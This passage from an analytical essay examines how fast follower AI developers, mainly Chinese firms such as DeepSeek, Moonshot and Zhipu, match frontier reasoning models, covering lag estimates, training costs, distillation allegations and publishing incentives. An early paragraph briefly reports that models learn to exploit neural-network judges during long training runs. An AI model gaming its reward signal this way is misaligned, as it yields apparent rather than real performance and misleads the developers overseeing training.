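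Most of DeepSeek's tools came from published research. *DeepSeek-R1* builds on chain-of-thought prompting, a 2022 technique for getting models to write out intermediate steps, and on the training algorithm GRPO. DeepSeek itself had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1.

The company then had to find out what worked on a large scale. It suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit the model, so it left them out at first. It did not use neural networks to judge answers to reasoning problems, because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long training runs. It also tried step-by-step scoring and a form of search, and reported that both failed. Developers rarely publish failures like these, and doing so could save others from repeating them.

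Moonshot AI also used neither of those techniques in Kimi k1.5. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the model as emphasising long reasoning and practical ways to scale up training. Two companies arrived at similar, fairly simple recipes within about four months of o1, which suggests that much of the difficulty was knowing that the approach was worth trying at scale.

Release dates may overstate how long the followers needed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out more than five months after the announcement. Following was also fast in biology, where a small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. On one accuracy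 measure, the team's system scored about 80%, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

These cases are good evidence that developers learn from a rival's success, but weaker evidence that they had been waiting for one. DeepSeek and Alibaba were both using reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning in 2024, so neither was purely free-riding. However, in the symmetric equilibrium of the bandit model, developers who free-ride on each other still run small trials while a project looks doubtful, then commit full effort once somebody succeeds. To tell whether DeepSeek was waiting, we would need to know whether it would have run a large trial sooner if it had expected nobody else to.

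### How far behind the followers are

Researchers estimate a follower's lag by scoring many models on the same tests and finding when the leaders first reached the follower's current score. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. In its statistical model, the chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

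1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI scores models on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high. If V4 solves half the tasks on a test, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93%. CAISI judged V4 about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

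Epoch AI takes a similar approach with an index that combines many benchmarks. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses it to compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a version limited to hacking and computer security. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute from 70 tests of specific cyber skills.

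| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | The same, cyber skills only | 4–7 months |
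| Barry, later in 2026 | The same, cyber skills only | 6–7 months |

These estimates differ largely because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 appeared only two months behind. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics (97% to 100% on one test) but scored much lower on an unpublished test of software engineering (44% to 78%). Developers can tune a model for public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer estimates are probably closer to what customers would find on unfamiliar work. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the result, but it chose its tests before seeing the scores.

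Small differences between estimates of the lag also mean little, because the underlying scores are uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026, slightly less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. But Epoch AI (2026) gives a range of 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6, which covers the scores of closed models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi.

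News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes the followers seem to be catching up faster than they are. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. Such gaps shrink as tests become too easy. If GPT-5.5's advantage over V4 stays constant, the gap is 43 percentage points on a test where V4 scores 50%, but less than 5 on one where V4 scores 95%.

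A lag of four to eight months leaves little time for waiting. A follower might need three months to train a model, which leaves one to five months to work out the new method and test it. Companies that follow this closely must already have the researchers, computers and experimental results they need.

### What catching up costs

A follower can train a model of a given ability with less computation than the leader used, but much of the reduction comes from training it later. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took 3.3 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. DeepSeek V3.2, released nine months later, took about one-eighth as many and scored higher on Epoch's index. If training costs fall fourfold each year, as Amodei estimated, that would account for a factor of nearly three over nine months. The remaining factor of about 2.7 includes DeepSeek's own improvements,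 anything it copied from others, and errors in the estimates.

These figures cover only the training of the final model. Epoch AI reports that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. Followers would run few experiments if they could learn everything they needed from leaders. They can learn which direction to take by watching a rival succeed, but they still have to do much of the research.

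Chinese developers also build very large models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). A joint report by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China found that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, which they sustain with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. They still spend far less than the leading US developers. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

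### What followers take from leaders' models

Followers can reduce the cost of catching up by training on the answers of a leader's model. This is now called distillation, though the term originally meant training one model to reproduce the probabilities that another assigns to every possible output. Customers of a closed model usually see only its answers, so the current dispute is about copying answers.

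Distillation can be very effective. DeepSeek used R1 to produce about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens, and trained smaller models from Alibaba on them. The 32-billion-parameter model then scored 72.6% on AIME, not far below R1's 79.8%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 28.9%, so a small model can't learn everything from a larger one. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computation needed for a broadly capable model several-fold, but calls the evidence patchy.

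According to testimony by Mahmood, OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy its models. Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to question Claude, its AI model. The Next Web reports the number of exchanges for each company. The last column of the table below assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI takes from the researcher Nathan Lambert.

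| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | 130 billion |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | 1.5 billion |

If these figures are right, MiniMax collected enough data to improve its models substantially. DeepSeek collected less than half as much as it used to distil R1 into Alibaba's models, so Claude was probably not a major source of DeepSeek's abilities. DeepSeek could have collected more from other companies' models, or from Claude through accounts that Anthropic missed.

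In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further, naming six companies and calling distillation the core of those companies' strategy. But at least eight of the twelve models they list as sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 came out after R1's release in January 2025, including GPT-5 that August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek could have used these later models only for later work, including some of its updates to R1 and V3, so the list is poor evidence about how the company matched o1.

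In July, China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations as lacking "any actual evidence" (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It said that Chinese models appear very soon after American ones and that many American companies distil Chinese models. In September, it called the agencies' claims unfounded, according to MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026). DeepSeek had not publicly answered the February allegations when The Next Web reported on them.

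The ministry's argument about timing is weak, because a company could collect a few billion tokens quickly and use them late in training. The ministry fairly describes common practice among American companies, but DeepSeek lets anyone modify R1, while OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' answers to build imitations. Large-scale copying probably took place, since Anthropic could count the exchanges in its own records, though outsiders can't check those records. The claim that copying is the core of Chinese developers' work has much less support.

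Cyber tests offer some evidence of the limits of copying. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 failed to take full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models succeeded in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, may explain the gap. Closed models refuse many hacking requests, so a company that relied on their answers would have few hacking examples to copy.

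A later Chinese model did better. According to the House committees, an American developer found in September that Zhipu AI's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu AI would have had difficulty copying Mythos Preview because the public could not use it. It may have distilled other American models, as the agencies allege, but it probably also did much of the work itself.

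### Why developers don't simply wait

Neither leaders nor followers behave like free-riders overall. Tufts University's *What We've Learned from the DeepSeek AI Shock, a Year Later* cites a JPMorgan estimate that the largest American cloud companies invested about $340 billion in AI in 2025. This is weak evidence against the free-riding models, though, because much of the money pays for serving customers. The models also predict full effort on any project that already looks better than the safe option, so free-riding should appear only in doubtful lines of research, which companies seldom discuss.

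In those lines of research, the leaders may be the ones who wait. Epoch AI suggests that developers with few chips have more reason to try risky, efficient designs, while a leader has more to lose if a design fails in a huge training run. The leader can then adopt whatever works, especially if the smaller developer publishes it. In Das and colleagues' model, the player with the better safe option likewise experiments less. But the transformer, modern language models and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, so the leaders can't have left most of the important experiments to others.

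One possible explanation for the high spending is that a follower earns only a small share of the first developer's reward. In the earlier one-step example, a developer gained by waiting only if it could still earn more than 80% of that reward. If this explanation is right, leaders should spend less when following becomes more profitable. Cheap open-weight models won many customers on OpenRouter in 2026, and the leaders showed no sign of cutting back, although they had committed much of their spending in advance and the whole market was growing. The explanation also does little to show why Chinese developers experiment so much, since they can release models late and still sell them in China.

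Another explanation is that developers acquire some know-how only by doing the research. If so, followers should run many experiments of their own, and those with the most relevant experience should follow fastest. Both predictions fit the evidence. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use most of their research computing power for experiments, and DeepSeek had developed its training algorithm before o1 appeared. However, nobody outside these companies knows how many of the experiments aim to reproduce a rival's results rather than overtake the rival.

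Developers may also expect recursive gains, in which better models speed up the research that produces their successors. A leader would then invest in order to use its best model internally, even if rivals could soon copy what it sold. If those gains were large, followers should fall further behind. For example, if better models made the leader's research 20% faster than its followers', the followers would fall another 2.4 months' work behind each year.

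The estimates of lag don't show a steady increase, but they differ from one another by more than 2.4 months, so an increase could go undetected. DeepSeek wrote in December 2025 that closed models were improving faster than open ones and attributed this partly to its own shortage of computing power. The UK institute, by contrast, found that the lag in cyber skills had narrowed from the 6–10 months it measured through most of 2025. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that AI's contribution to the leaders' research was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. Leaders may still be spending because they expect larger gains, which these measurements can't rule out.

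Know-how is the best of the three explanations for what followers do. The other two, followers' small share and leaders' hopes of recursive gains, predict much the same spending by leaders for now. If rivals could sell near-identical models within weeks, a leader that cared only about sales would cut its research, but one that expected recursive gains would continue.

### What developers hide and what they publish

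Leading developers have made their progress harder to follow. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. It also hid o1's reasoning, which rivals could otherwise have used as training data. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about attempts to distill their models. The companies can't block distillation completely without inconveniencing customers. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

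Estimates of lag usually count from release dates, so they leave out the time a developer keeps a model to itself. For example, OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. If a leader holds a model back for four months and a follower releases a comparable one as soon as it is ready, a measured lag of six months means the follower is really ten months behind.

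Chinese developers became more open after DeepSeek released R1. Baidu, which had favoured closed models, released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a motive. Published weights let anyone run a model, examine its design and train it further. They don't reveal the training data or the experiments that failed, so a rival learns much more if the developer also publishes a detailed paper, as DeepSeek did for V3 and R1.

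A company that is behind loses little by publishing. OpenAI already knew how to train a reasoning model, so DeepSeek's paper mainly helped other followers. Open weights also attract customers who want to adapt a model or run it on their own computers. The House committees found that American companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, customisable and nearly as good as the leading closed ones.

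Publishing can also help a developer's own research. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that they hoped their smaller models would help others understand and improve reasoning models. DeepSeek can then use those improvements, much as in Li's model of discoveries that build on one another. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that open publication earns a company respect and attracts talented researchers.

The committees also see a political motive. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written about using cheap exports to create lasting dependence. But the committees were arguing for restrictions on Chinese models, and state encouragement doesn't show that companies published mainly for political reasons.

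If companies publish mainly because they are behind, they should become more secretive as they catch up. There are some signs of this. Alibaba releases the weights of most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separately, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Meta's change of policy fits this explanation less well. In 2024 it called open-source AI "the path forward", but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark as a closed model, although it was not clearly ahead of its rivals.
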